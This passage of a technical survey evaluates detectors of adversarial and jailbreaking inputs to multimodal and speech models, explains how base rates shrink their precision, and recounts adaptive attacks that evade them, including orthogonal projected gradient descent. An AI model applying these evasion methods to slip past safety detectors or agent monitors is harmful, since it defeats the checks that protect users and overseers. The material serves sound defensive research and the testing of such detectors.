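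JailGuard embeds each answer by averaging the embeddings of its words. It then lists each answer's cosine similarities to all the answers, including itself, rescales each list to add up to 1, and measures the KL divergence between every two lists. In an invented case with three answers, two are identical and the third has a similarity of 0.5 to both. The first answer's similarities are 1, 1 and 0.5, or 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 after rescaling. The third answer's are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, or 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 after rescaling. The divergence between these lists is 0.19, far above JailGuard's threshold of 0.025 for images. If the similarity were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the divergence would be 0.005 and the input would pass.

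The one exception to this rule is that JailGuard flags an input when the model refuses all eight copies, even though those answers agree.

The image test of JailGuard used MiniGPT-4, an open model, with 400 attacks and 600 benign inputs. Only half of the attacks were adversarial examples in the usual sense, and the rest were pictures containing written instructions. Recall was 88.25% and precision 74.00%, so JailGuard wrongly flagged about 124 of the 600 benign inputs, or 21%. On text-only prompts, recall was 86.10%, precision 80.58% and the false positive rate about 14%. The attackers in both tests did not know about the detector.

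Even these figures probably overstate performance somewhat. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold and the mix of alterations using 70% of the data, then reported results on all of it. The benign images came from training sets for MiniGPT-4 and a similar model, and a model may well answer more consistently about images it was trained on.

The false alarms show how hard it is to separate meaning from wording. A model asked to suggest names for a group chat gives different names every time, all of them good answers. When asked whether Antarctica is at the North or South Pole, it mostly gave one short sentence, but an occasional answer made the same point in very different words and raised the divergence to 0.11, more than five times the threshold for text. Averaging word embeddings may also cause missed attacks. "Red" and "green" appear in similar sentences and tend to have similar embeddings,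 so the two opposite answers about the traffic light might look nearly alike.

Making more copies catches more attacks but also makes a benign input more likely to produce a stray answer. In a smaller test on 200 image inputs, recall rose from 60% with two copies to 100% with 32. For most kinds of alteration, accuracy peaked between 6 and 14 copies and then fell.

Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard against informed attackers only on text. Two versions of JailGuard concentrate their changes on the sentences that seem most important, and the attackers tried to make them pick the wrong sentences. Recall fell from 90% to 84% for one version and from 84% to 82.5% for the other. The test was mild because the attackers didn't try to make their prompts survive the changes.

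An outside test by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), reported in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave more mixed results. They ran JailGuard on five models, using jailbreaking images that were not designed to evade it. Recall ranged from 32.25% on InstructBLIP to 94.00% on GPT-4V, with 69.50% on MiniGPT-4. They attribute the range to the models' safety training. If a model complies with a harmful request however the image is altered, its answers all agree and JailGuard finds no difference between them to detect. This explanation fits GPT-4V better than InstructBLIP, which they elsewhere count among the models with strong safety training. Their test also included attacks that had failed, whereas Zhang and colleagues kept only attacks that worked.

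### CIDER: comparing the image with the question

Xu and Qi's team built a detector, CIDER, to avoid depending on the model's answers. They reasoned that an image optimised to get a harmful question answered will take on some of the question's content. Removing noise from the image should remove part of that content and make the image less similar to the question.

CIDER embeds the question and the image with the encoders of LLaVA, an open vision-language model. It then cleans the image with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise step by step, and embeds the result after every 50 steps up to 350. It flags the image if, for any of these cleaned versions,

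cos(question, original image) − cos(question, cleaned image) > t.

The check does not use the assistant it protects, so its recall is the same for any assistant. It takes about one second, while JailGuard multiplies the response time by eight or nine.

When attackers didn't know about CIDER, it caught 79.69% of jailbreaking attempts from one attack and 93.87% from a second. Xu, Qi and colleagues describe the first test as 800 pairs of questions and images, but no whole number out of 800 gives 79.69%, while 510 out of 640 does. The test used 160 questions, so each was paired with only four images if the total was 640, or five if it was 800. These were apparently the same few images each time, so the test covers many requests but hardly any variety of images.

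The missed attempts mattered less than the recall suggests. CIDER cut the share of attempts that got a harmful answer from LLaVA from about 60% to zero, so the fifth that it missed must have been attempts that would have failed against LLaVA anyway. On MiniGPT-4, the share of successful attacks fell from 57% to 9%.

False positives are the bigger problem. Xu, Qi and colleagues set CIDER's threshold to flag only 5% of clean images, but the protected models' scores fell by about 30% on MM-Vet, a benchmark of ordinary questions about images. CIDER refuses to answer when it flags an image, and a refusal presumably scores zero, so it may have flagged roughly 30% of these harmless inputs. Passing the cleaned image to the model instead of refusing hardly lowered the scores, which also suggests that the refusals caused the drop, but it removed much of the protection.

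A likely explanation is that they set the threshold using clean images paired with harmful questions unrelated to the pictures. Ordinary questions are usually about what the picture shows, and cleaning blurs some of that detail, which can reduce the similarity even without an attack.

The detection also works without the diffusion model. When non-local means, one of the feature-squeezing filters, replaced it, an average of 5.13% of attacks succeeded, compared with 3.16% with the diffusion model, though the protected models also scored lower on ordinary questions. Xu, Qi and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about CIDER. Its encoders are public, so such an attacker could compute the score in advance, as the informed attackers on feature squeezing did.

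### MirrorCheck: drawing the caption and comparing the pictures

MirrorCheck, by Fares and colleagues, checks the model's caption against the input image. It generates a picture from the caption with an image generator such as Stable Diffusion, then embeds both pictures with one or more image encoders. If the model captions a photograph of a dog as "a red car", the generator produces a picture of a car, the two embeddings have a low cosine similarity, and the detector flags the photograph.

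Unlike the other transformation detectors, MirrorCheck doesn't depend on the perturbation being fragile, because a high-confidence attack that survives compression still produces a caption that doesn't match the picture. But the detector needs an encoder that the attack hasn't also fooled. In one test, adversarial images had a higher average similarity (0.807) than clean images (0.750), so they looked more normal. Recall was 36.8% and the false positive rate was 63.6%. The attacker had probably used the same encoder to make the images, since the other four encoders caught 87% to 92% of them.

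The tests used 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial images. Averaging the scores of five encoders gave recall of 78% to 91% and a false positive rate of 9% to 22%, depending on the model and attack. The attackers did not adapt their attacks to the detector. Fares and colleagues chose the threshold that maximized the difference between recall and the false positive rate, which requires examples of the attack.

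A second version of MirrorCheck picks the generator and encoders at random and adds a little random noise to the encoders' parameters each time. Its accuracy against static attackers ranged from 67% to 99%, although most of these figures match the best of 15 settings in the fuller results. The 67% was for MiniGPT-4, where the adapted versions of JailGuard and CIDER both reached 85%. The task there was answering questions about images, and a correct answer such as "Yes" may not describe the picture, which leaves the generator little to draw from. For the same reason, MirrorCheck isn't an obvious defence against jailbreaking, where the harmful answer may have nothing to do with the image.

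Fares and colleagues rightly tested attackers who knew the whole system, but their two tests gave conflicting results. In the first, the randomised version was more than 98% accurate with seven or more encoders, though the test used only ten images. A detector that catches ten out of ten attacks could plausibly still have a true miss rate as high as one in four.

The second test used a different attack objective. The table shows the detector's accuracy when the attacker knew every encoder.

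| Encoders | Without added noise | With added noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 70% |
| 3 | 65% | 75% |
| 4 | 65% | 75% |
| 5 | 75% | 85% |

Fares and colleagues say that accuracy "remains high", which is hard to reconcile with the upper rows. If half of these images were clean, as in the main tests, the detector with one encoder did no better than guessing. More encoders clearly help, and the attackers also got captions that were further from the ones they wanted. This is to be expected if an attacker has to produce a false caption that still generates a picture resembling the original. It is not known how well the detector would work against a better attack.

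### Reading the model's internal features

A defender with access to the model's inner layers can look for tampering without comparing answers. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes SAEgis, a detector that does this for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. SAEgis runs the model once, on the image as received, and checks its inner layers for signs of an attack.

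The sparse autoencoder rebuilds the model's internal activations from a list of 32,768 features. At most 64 of them can be active for each image token, the unit in which the model processes parts of a picture. The researchers trained the autoencoder on 500,000 ordinary samples, then compared 800 clean images with 100 adversarial ones and kept the 256 features that responded most to the attacks. To test a new image, SAEgis calculates the average number of these features active per token and flags the image if the average exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set so that only 2% of a separate set of 100 clean images exceed it.

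The researchers also tried MagNet's approach of flagging inputs that the autoencoder rebuilds badly, but it rebuilt clean and adversarial images almost equally well. For detection, which features are active evidently matters more than how well they rebuild the input.

The tests used three attacks and three image collections, two of everyday images and one of medical images. The table gives average precision and recall in per cent. The "new images" column covers detectors fitted to one collection and tested on another. The "new attack" column covers detectors fitted to an older attack and tested on two newer ones, and its figures are averages of the separate results for each collection. "Hidden states" is a simpler detector that compares the model's raw activations with the averages for clean and adversarial images. PIP is an earlier detector that uses the model's attention to an irrelevant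 question.

| Detector | Same images and attack | New images | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEgis, one layer | 98.1 / 89.9 | 93.3 / 85.3 | 95.2 / 40.7 |
| SAEgis, three layers | 97.7 / 97.0 | 93.1 / 96.2 | 98.6 / 95.8 |
| Hidden states, three layers | 97.6 / 98.6 | 71.4 / 99.9 | 99.3 / 96.8 |
| PIP | 97.8 / 92.4 | 96.8 / 70.4 | 97.6 / 83.2 |

No attacker in these tests knew of the detector. Each test had 100 clean and 100 adversarial images, so a difference of a point or two represents only one or two images.

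The main advantage of SAEgis is on unfamiliar kinds of images. The simpler detector works just as well on familiar ones, but when it was fitted to medical images and tested on everyday ones, it flagged between 20 and 96 of the 100 clean images, depending on the attack and the collection. SAEgis degrades less, but it can still raise many false alarms. With three layers, fitted to medical images and tested on one of the everyday collections, it had a precision of 81.9% and a recall of 100% against the newest attack, which means it flagged 22 of 100 clean images, compared with a target of 2%. The threshold was set using clean medical images, so resetting it on clean images from the actual application should remove many of these false alarms.

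The new-attack results are more fragile than they appear in the three-layer row. With one layer, recall fell from about 87% on the two newer attacks to 41%, because the older attack activated partly different features in that layer. Adding two earlier layers, which respond to fine textures and edges, restored recall. The two newer attacks are also similar and activated nearly the same features, so they are not fully independent tests. The researchers also chose the layers partly by how well they detected the newest attack.

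SAEgis has a much lower false positive rate than transformation detectors on familiar images, and it needs no extra runs of the model. But it requires examples of attacks to choose its features, as well as access to the model's internals. Reading internal activations does not by itself protect against an informed attacker. He et al. evaded Metzen's detector, which also read a classifier's inner layers, with very small changes to the image. *Sparse Autoencoders* includes no comparable test.

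### Assistants that take speech

None of these four papers tests an audio-language model, which replies to a recording in free text and so raises the same problem of wording. The 2026 test of WaveGuard on Whisper comes closer, but Whisper only transcribes, and the test measured how well a filter restored its transcripts.

JailGuard's method should be the easiest to adapt to audio. Instead of rotating and blurring a picture, a detector could compress the recording with several codecs and compare the assistant's replies by meaning. MirrorCheck would be harder to adapt, because a reply to a spoken question seldom describes the recording, so a generator could not rebuild the sound from it. A defender could instead ask the assistant to transcribe each copy of the recording and compare the transcripts, as WaveGuard does. This would catch an attack that changes the transcript, but could miss one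 that changes only the reply.

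## What the reported precision becomes when attacks are rare

The voting detector's 93.5% precision depends on half the clips in its test being attacks. A telephone menu would receive a much smaller share of attacks, perhaps one in 1,000 commands or one in a million. Even if the detector caught the same share of attacks and flagged the same share of harmless commands as in the test, nearly all its alarms would be false, because harmless commands would far outnumber attacks.

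### Precision at other base rates

Suppose a detector receives N inputs and a share p of them, the base rate, is adversarial. With recall r, it flags rpN attacks. With a false positive rate of f, it also flags f(1 − p)N benign inputs. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels out:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

This assumes that r and f don't change with p, which is reasonable only if the attacks and benign inputs resemble those in the test.

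On 900 adversarial and 900 benign clips, the two-vote rule of Rajaratnam and colleagues correctly flagged about 821 attacks and wrongly flagged about 57 benign clips, for a precision of 93.5% and a false positive rate of 6.3%. At the same rates, if only 100 of 100,000 clips were attacks, the detector would catch 91 of them and flag about 6,330 benign clips, so its precision would be 1.4%.

The table repeats this calculation for several of the detectors described earlier. The last column shows the number of false alarms per attack caught when one input in 1,000 is adversarial.

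| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Precision, 1 in 2 | Precision, 1 in 100 | Precision, 1 in 1,000 | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six audio transformations, two votes | 91.2% | 6.3% | 93.5% | 13% | 1.4% | 69 |
| Six audio transformations, three votes | 88.1% | 3.6% | 96.1% | 20% | 2.4% | 41 |
| Band-pass filter alone | 40.6% | 1.1% | 97.3% | 27% | 3.5% | 28 |
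| Feature squeezing, MNIST | 98.2% | 4.0% | 96.1% | 20% | 2.4% | 41 |
| Feature squeezing, ImageNet | 85.9% | 8.3% | 91.2% | 9.4% | 1.0% | 97 |
| Four speech recognisers | 99.8% | 0.04% | 99.96% | 96% | 71% | 0.4 |

The precision of the first five detectors drops from good in the "1 in 2" column to poor in the "1 in 1,000" column. Only the comparison of four speech recognisers still has useful precision at 1 in 1,000, but its false positive rate is based on a single false alarm.

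The ranking of detectors also changes when attacks are rare. Rajaratnam and colleagues ranked their detectors by F1 on a test with equal numbers of attacks and benign clips, where the two-vote rule came first and the band-pass filter last. At one attack in 1,000, the two-vote rule's F1 would be 0.028, below the three-vote rule's (0.047) and the band-pass filter's (0.064). The researchers chose F1 because they considered catching attacks and keeping the system usable equally important. On a balanced test, though, F1 hardly penalises a false positive rate that would make the system tiresome to use.

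Balanced or nearly balanced tests are common in other areas too. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for signs of tampering in the actions of AI agents. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and that share stayed fixed within each evaluation.

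### The base-rate fallacy

Computer security researchers have known about this problem for decades. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explains it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it. Most people guess much higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

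Axelsson then imagines a small office network that produces a million log records and suffers two break-ins a day. Each break-in affects ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. If a detector caught every break-in and had a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be real. Lowering recall to 70% would reduce precision only to 58%, but raising the false positive rate to 1 in 1,000 would reduce it to about 2%. When attacks are this rare, precision depends much more on the false positive rate than on recall.

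Axelsson says these break-in numbers were assumptions, because real figures were hard to get. Tests of adversarial images and recordings don't supply a base rate either, since the researchers made all the attacks. A real base rate may also change quickly. A service might see no attacks for months and then hundreds in a day after someone publishes a working tool. The average precision over the year wouldn't describe either period.

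*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) distinguishes two mistakes. One is reporting a measure that doesn't suit the application, such as plain accuracy when attacks are rare. The other is reporting a suitable measure but ignoring the base rate when interpreting it. The 93.5% figure is easy to misread in the second way, because it is correct for the test but is a poor guide to how well the detector would work on a telephone menu, where attacks would be rarer.

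### How low the false positive rate has to be

For half of all alarms to be real, rp must equal f(1 − p), so the false positive rate has to be

f = rp / (1 − p).

With recall of 91.2% and one attack in 1,000 inputs, the false positive rate would have to be 0.09% for half of the alarms to be real. That is about one seventieth of the two-vote rule's actual rate. For nine in ten alarms to be real, the rate would have to be about 0.01%.

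Raising the threshold would still leave most alarms false. At the stricter setting that Xu and colleagues used to compare feature squeezing with MagNet on CIFAR-10 (61.9% recall, 1.28% false positives), precision would rise from 1.7% to only 4.6% if one input in 1,000 were an attack. The detector would also miss many more attacks.

Reporting recall at a fixed, very low false positive rate is therefore more informative. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) did this for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text for a language model to process. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its detector caught 65.3% of the attacks, while PromptGuard, the best earlier detector in the comparison, caught 9.4%. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, precision is about 40% for PromptShield and 9% for PromptGuard. The same measurement can be made for detectors of adversarial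 audio and images.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) also recommends testing at fixed low false positive rates. A rate of 1% is not especially low when attacks are rare. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, a detector with that rate has a precision of at most about 9%, even if it catches every attack.

### What a small test can establish

Rates this low are hard to measure with the test sets that researchers usually have. If a detector's true false positive rate is f, the chance that it flags none of n independent benign inputs is (1 − f)ⁿ. For n = 100, this chance is 5% when f is about 3%. So a detector that raises no false alarms on 100 benign clips could still have a true rate of up to about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. For other test sizes with no false alarms, this upper limit is approximately 3/n.

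Mel inversion, one of the speech transformations that best resisted an informed attacker, flagged none of 100 benign clips. If one clip in 1,000 were an attack, its precision could be anywhere from 3% to 100%, even if it caught every attack. Showing with 95% confidence that its false positive rate is below 0.09% would take about 3,300 benign clips with no false alarms.

The uncertainty is also large when a test produces only a few false alarms. The four speech recognisers together flagged one of 2,400 benign clips. The 95% confidence interval for their true false-alarm rate runs from 0.001% to 0.23%, so the 71% precision in the table could be anything from 30% to 99%. Xu and colleagues also reported a false positive rate of 0.40% on MNIST, which would be two images out of about 500. Sampling error hardly matters for the two-vote rule, because with 57 false alarms, the precision at one attack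 in 1,000 is between about 1.1% and 1.9%.

One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, which would imply a precision of 100% at any base rate. They sensibly also report the upper limit on its false positive rate, 0.4%, and the precision that limit implies when one session in 50 is an attack, 77%.

These limits assume that the benign inputs are independent, but they often aren't. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) makes this point about network traffic, where thousands of records may come from a few sessions. One hundred clips from ten speakers similarly provide less evidence than 100 clips from 100 speakers, because a detector that wrongly flags one clip of a person's voice is likely to flag others from the same person.

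### What accuracy and AUC hide

If one input in 1,000 is an attack, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate. The two-vote rule, which catches nine attacks in ten, would be only 93.7% accurate. When attacks are this rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on how a detector classifies benign inputs.

AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, but it averages recall over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%. A detector could catch no attacks at false positive rates below 0.1% and still have an AUC of 0.999, because those rates make up only a thousandth of the range. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026), a study of a surgical robot, describes how this can happen. A few clean inputs with very high scores barely lower the AUC, but to keep false alarms rare, the defender has to set the threshold above those scores, and any attack that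 scores below the threshold goes undetected.

Two detectors can have almost the same AUC but very different precision. Abbasi and colleagues tested a monitor that uses a language model to check whether an agent's latest action serves the user's request. They ran it with two language models, using its standard rule for raising alarms.

| Language model | AUC | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 1 in 50 |
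|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.930 | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.934 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32% |

The second version raises less than a quarter as many false alarms, which matters far more to the person who checks them than a 0.004 difference in AUC.

### Which attacks and which benign inputs

The formula uses a single recall figure, but feature squeezing's recall on CIFAR-10 depended heavily on the many versions of CW in the test. Counting each of the five attack methods once, however many versions it had, would lower average recall from 84.5% to about 68%. Neither average predicts how the detector would perform against an attacker who uses only FGSM, the method it detects least often. If one input in 100 were such an attack, precision would be 4%, compared with 15% for the reported mix.

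The false positive rate depends just as much on the benign inputs. Abbasi and colleagues included harmless sessions that looked suspicious. When one session in 50 was an attack, one detector's precision was 11.7% if all the benign sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they all looked suspicious.

For speech, the equivalent of a suspicious-looking session is a clip that is hard to recognise. The model got about 10% of the benign clips wrong, and the two-vote rule flagged about 35% of those, against 3% of the rest. In a noisy kitchen, where the model might get 30% wrong, the false positive rate would be nearly 13%, and precision at one attack in 1,000 would fall from 1.4% to 0.7%. This assumes that noise makes clips hard in the same way as whatever caused the model's errors in the test.

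### When a low precision is tolerable

A detector with 1.4% precision raises 69 false alarms for each attack it catches, but it can still be worth using. Responding to every alarm is worthwhile if the response stops the attack and a successful attack does more than 69 times as much harm as a false alarm. For example, a fraudulent bank transfer does far more than 69 times as much harm as asking a caller to repeat a word.

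With the two-vote rule, callers would have to repeat about one harmless command in 16. Since the model had misrecognised about 60% of the falsely flagged clips anyway, only about one harmless command in 40 would have to be repeated after the model had recognised it correctly. Many callers would put up with that annoyance. But asking for a repeat stops an attack only if the attacker can't repeat the command. If the adversarial sound comes from a video playing near the phone, the video could play the command a second time.

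Akinrele and Gowda suggest passing uncertain cases to a second check, either a model that uses more computing or a human reviewer. With the two-vote rule and one attack in 1,000, about 6.4% of clips would go on to the second check, which would take much less computing than running it on every clip. But these clips would be harder to classify, many of them mumbled or noisy, so the second check's false positive rate would probably be higher than on ordinary speech.

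Human reviewers tolerate far fewer false alarms than software does. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), a revised version of the same argument, Axelsson cites studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills, which suggest that most would already have lost faith in a device if half its alarms were false. Attackers can exploit this, and Axelsson mentions the old advice to burglars to break in during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

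Low precision is hardest to accept when the response does harm, as when a car brakes or a service locks someone's account. It is also a problem when a detector makes decisions continuously. The RAVEN II monitor makes 15,850 decisions an hour, so even a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean about 16 false alarms an hour during an operation. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested detectors of unusual events in surveillance video, requiring them to catch 90% of the unusual frames. Even on the collections they were fitted to, they raised a median of 26,406 false alarms an hour at ten frames a second, or over 70% of all frames. Because neighbouring frames look alike, a guard would see fewer, longer alarms, but the total time under alarm would be the same.

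### Counting alarms per user

An online service can look at all the inputs from one account together. Suppose each of 1,000 customers sends 20 clips, and one customer is an attacker whose clips are all adversarial. The two-vote rule should flag about 18 of the attacker's clips and one or two from a typical benign customer. If the service acts only when an account reaches seven alarms, it will almost certainly catch the attacker. If false alarms are independent, it will wrongly act against about one benign customer in 6,600, and its precision will be 87%, even though one attacker in 1,000 accounts is the same base rate as one adversarial clip in 1,000.

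But false alarms are unlikely to be independent, because some people's speech is consistently harder for the model to recognize. At the rates above, the detector would flag about 19% of the clips from a customer whose speech the model gets wrong half the time, and that customer would have about a 7% chance of reaching seven alarms in 20 clips. If 2% of customers were like this, precision would drop to about 40%, and most of the people wrongly accused would be customers whose speech the model already recognizes poorly.

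Repeated attempts help the attacker if the service rejects flagged clips but doesn't count them. A detector with 91.2% recall would miss at least one of 20 adversarial clips about 84% of the time, again assuming independence. Some missed clips may be failed attacks, which would make the attacker's chance of success lower.

Counting alarms also lets a service notice attackers who are still searching for an input that works. Xu and colleagues argue that an online service could use detection to identify and exclude malicious clients, even when their attempts fail. On ImageNet, feature squeezing flagged 25% of failed attacks and 8.3% of benign images. A single alarm would be weak evidence of an attack, but 100 failed attacks would raise about 25 alarms and 100 benign images about eight, which is a fairly clear difference. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses a similar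 idea for computer networks and proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all.

An attacker can defeat such counting by spreading the attempts over many accounts. An attacker who has a copy of the model can do the whole search offline and submit one finished input. The service then has only that input to judge, so the relevant figure is again the precision of a single alarm.

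## How to test a detector against an attacker who knows it

Precision depends on recall, which an attacker who knows the detector can lower. In Yu and colleagues' informed attacks on ImageNet, feature squeezing flagged harmless images at least 50 times as often as adversarial ones, so an alarm made it less likely that an image was adversarial.

### The number to report

A test should report how often the attacker gets an input both misread and past the detector. Write ε for the perturbation budget, y for the correct label of an input x, and t for the detector's threshold. The attacker succeeds on x by finding an x′ such that

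d(x, x′) ≤ ε, f(x′) ≠ y and score(x′) ≤ t.

In a targeted attack, the classifier's output f(x′) for the adversarial input x′ must equal the attacker's chosen label. The undetected success rate is the share of test inputs for which at least one attack finds an x′ that succeeds and evades the detector. The tester must fix the detection threshold t beforehand, using benign inputs and a stated false positive rate, because otherwise a detector could score well by flagging almost everything.

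A test needs to count the recordings that both deliver the attacker's phrase and escape detection, because you can't work out that number from separate counts of misreadings and alarms. WaveGuard's adaptive test gives only the separate counts for LPC at a noise limit of 1,000, so anywhere from 27 to 55 in 100 recordings could have delivered the phrase undetected.

If attacks succeed undetected on 30% of the inputs, at least 30% are vulnerable, since the tester has a working example for each. The remaining 70% is an upper bound on the detector's robustness, because a better attack might succeed on some of those inputs too. The tester should count an input as vulnerable if any attack succeeds on it, because a real attacker could try them all. If one attack succeeds on 20 of 100 inputs and another on 15, and five inputs are vulnerable to both, the rate is 30%.

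### Three rounds of broken detectors

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject. They began with a static attacker who used their own CW attack, and six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported. Metzen's detector, which reads a classifier's inner layers, had caught 99% of images from two simpler attacks. Against CW, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of adversarial images and flagged 28% of benign ones.

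"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" describes attacks that were built for each of ten detectors and evaded all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple image collections.

A third kind of attacker knew how the detector worked but not its trained parameters. To imitate this attacker, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained one copy of the defence on each half, attacked the first copy and tested the resulting images on the second. One of the ten detectors, by Grosse and colleagues, is a digit classifier with an extra class for adversarial images. The transferred attack fooled it 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than the same attack needed on an undefended classifier.

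Handwritten digits make a poor test, as a detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel shows. It relied on a statistical difference between clean and adversarial images. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, that difference came from the border of the picture, which is almost always pure black until an ordinary attack lightens it slightly. Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border.

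A tester who stops after one informed attack can make a detector look more robust than it is. Another detector runs the classifier 30 times with random parts switched off and flags the image if the outputs vary too much. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack simply added this variation to the objective, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They traced the problem to the variation term, which depended on probabilities. These can change by several orders of magnitude, so no fixed weight could balance the term against the others. With a different objective, they evaded this detector too.

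By 2020 many designers were testing their defences against informed attackers, but often not well enough. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the source of the attack that broke the temporal-dependency check for speech, reports successful attacks on all thirteen defences it examined. These defences came from leading machine-learning conferences, and their designers had attempted adaptive tests. Only some of the thirteen were detectors.

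Detectors pose a special difficulty because the attacker has two goals, fooling the model and keeping the alarm silent. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, found that attacks which pursue both goals at once often overdo one at the expense of the other. Their attack works on one goal at a time. If a is the gradient for fooling the model and b is the gradient for evading the detector, it can step along

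a − (a·b / |b|²) b,

which is the part of a at right angles to b. A small step in this direction makes the model's error worse and leaves the detector's score nearly unchanged. With this method they evaded four recent detectors, reducing both the classifiers' accuracy and the detection rate to 0%.

### Why a robust detector implies a robust classifier

All these results came after someone had built an attack. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows how to judge claims about a detector without attacking it, by comparing them with what ordinary classifiers can do.

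A detector is robust on an image x at distance ε if it accepts x and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. Tramèr proves that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects an image and correctly labels every image within ε/2 of x.

The classifier works as follows. Given an image x̂, which an attacker may have altered, it runs the detector. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier uses the detector's label. If not, it searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The proof that this label is right takes three steps:

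1. The attacker moved x by at most ε/2, so x is within ε/2 of x̂. The detector accepts x, so the search always has something to find.
2. The search may find some other accepted image, x′, instead. Since x′ is within ε/2 of x̂ and x̂ is within ε/2 of x, x′ is within ε of x.
3. The detector labels every image correctly that it accepts within ε of x. The classifier's answer is therefore right, whichever accepted image it finds.

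The argument applies to each image separately, so a detector robust on 75% of images at distance ε gives a classifier robust on at least 75% at ε/2. Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 gives a detector robust at ε if the detector rejects every image within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently.

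Nobody can run this classifier, because it has to search too many images. If ε/2 is four brightness levels, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take nine settings, which makes about 10^2,931 images. A faster search that follows gradients might miss the images the detector accepts. The theorem therefore allows a practical detector to exist even if no matching classifier is practical.

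Tramèr argues that a very strong detector should still surprise us, because nobody knows how to make classifiers more robust through computation alone. The construction that turns a detector into a robust classifier adds only computation after training, and no training data. Robustness seems to be limited by data, since classifiers trained on adversarial images can reach 100% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10's training images yet do much worse on new ones. This evidence is suggestive, and Tramèr concedes that the question is open.

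Results for defences with mathematical guarantees closely match the theorem. In Tramèr's comparison on CIFAR-10, the best classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% against changes of up to 4 brightness levels, and a detector had 37% against changes of up to 8. With both limits doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%.

### Twelve of fourteen claims

Tramèr converted the published results of 14 detectors into the robust accuracy each implied for a classifier. For 12 of them, the implied classifier would have been more robust than any known one. A CIFAR-10 detector that claimed 75% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2.9 implied a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best existing classifier had 30%. Feature squeezing, also among the 12, implied 67% on ImageNet at an L2 distance of 0.5, compared with 54% for the best existing classifier.

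The count of 12 includes some narrow cases, such as the detector by Yu and colleagues, which implied 7% where the best classifier had 5%. Most of the 14 had faced only static attacks, and Tramèr treated those results as estimates of the worst case, which not every designer had claimed. So the audit mainly shows how far results against static attacks are from robustness. The large gaps are still a good reason to expect that a stronger attack would succeed, as happened with several of these detectors.

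The same conversion works for audio. Tramèr's lower estimate of robust accuracy is 100% minus the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the model's ordinary error rate. For the two-vote rule of Rajaratnam and colleagues, that is 100 − 6.3 − 8.8 − 10, or about 75%. Their attack could move each sample by up to 255 steps. If the result held for every attack within that limit, it would imply that a keyword recogniser could get 75% of clips right under any noise of up to 127 steps. A researcher could train a recogniser on adversarial clips and see how close it comes to 75%.

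The theorem assumes a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning a detour is never shorter than the direct route. L2 and L-infinity satisfy it, but the usual measure for adversarial stickers, the number of adjacent pixels they cover, does not. The theorem also concerns detectors that stop every wrong label. Its comparison doesn't carry over directly to a speech detector that only stops attackers from producing a phrase of their choice, because that is a weaker guarantee.

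### Signs of a weak attack

An attack fails either because the detector is robust or because the attack is bad. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) proposed six signs of a bad attack. The table describes them, with the usual remedies.

| Sign | What the tester sees | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or missing, as with rounding | Replace the step with a smooth approximation |
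| Unstable predictions | The same input gives different outputs on each run | Average the gradient over many runs |
| Silent success | The search passed through a working example but returned a later one that fails | Keep the best example found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The objective was still improving when the search stopped | Use more steps or a different step size |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a stand-in model but not the real one | Choose a stand-in closer to the real one |
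| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the objective or the whole method |

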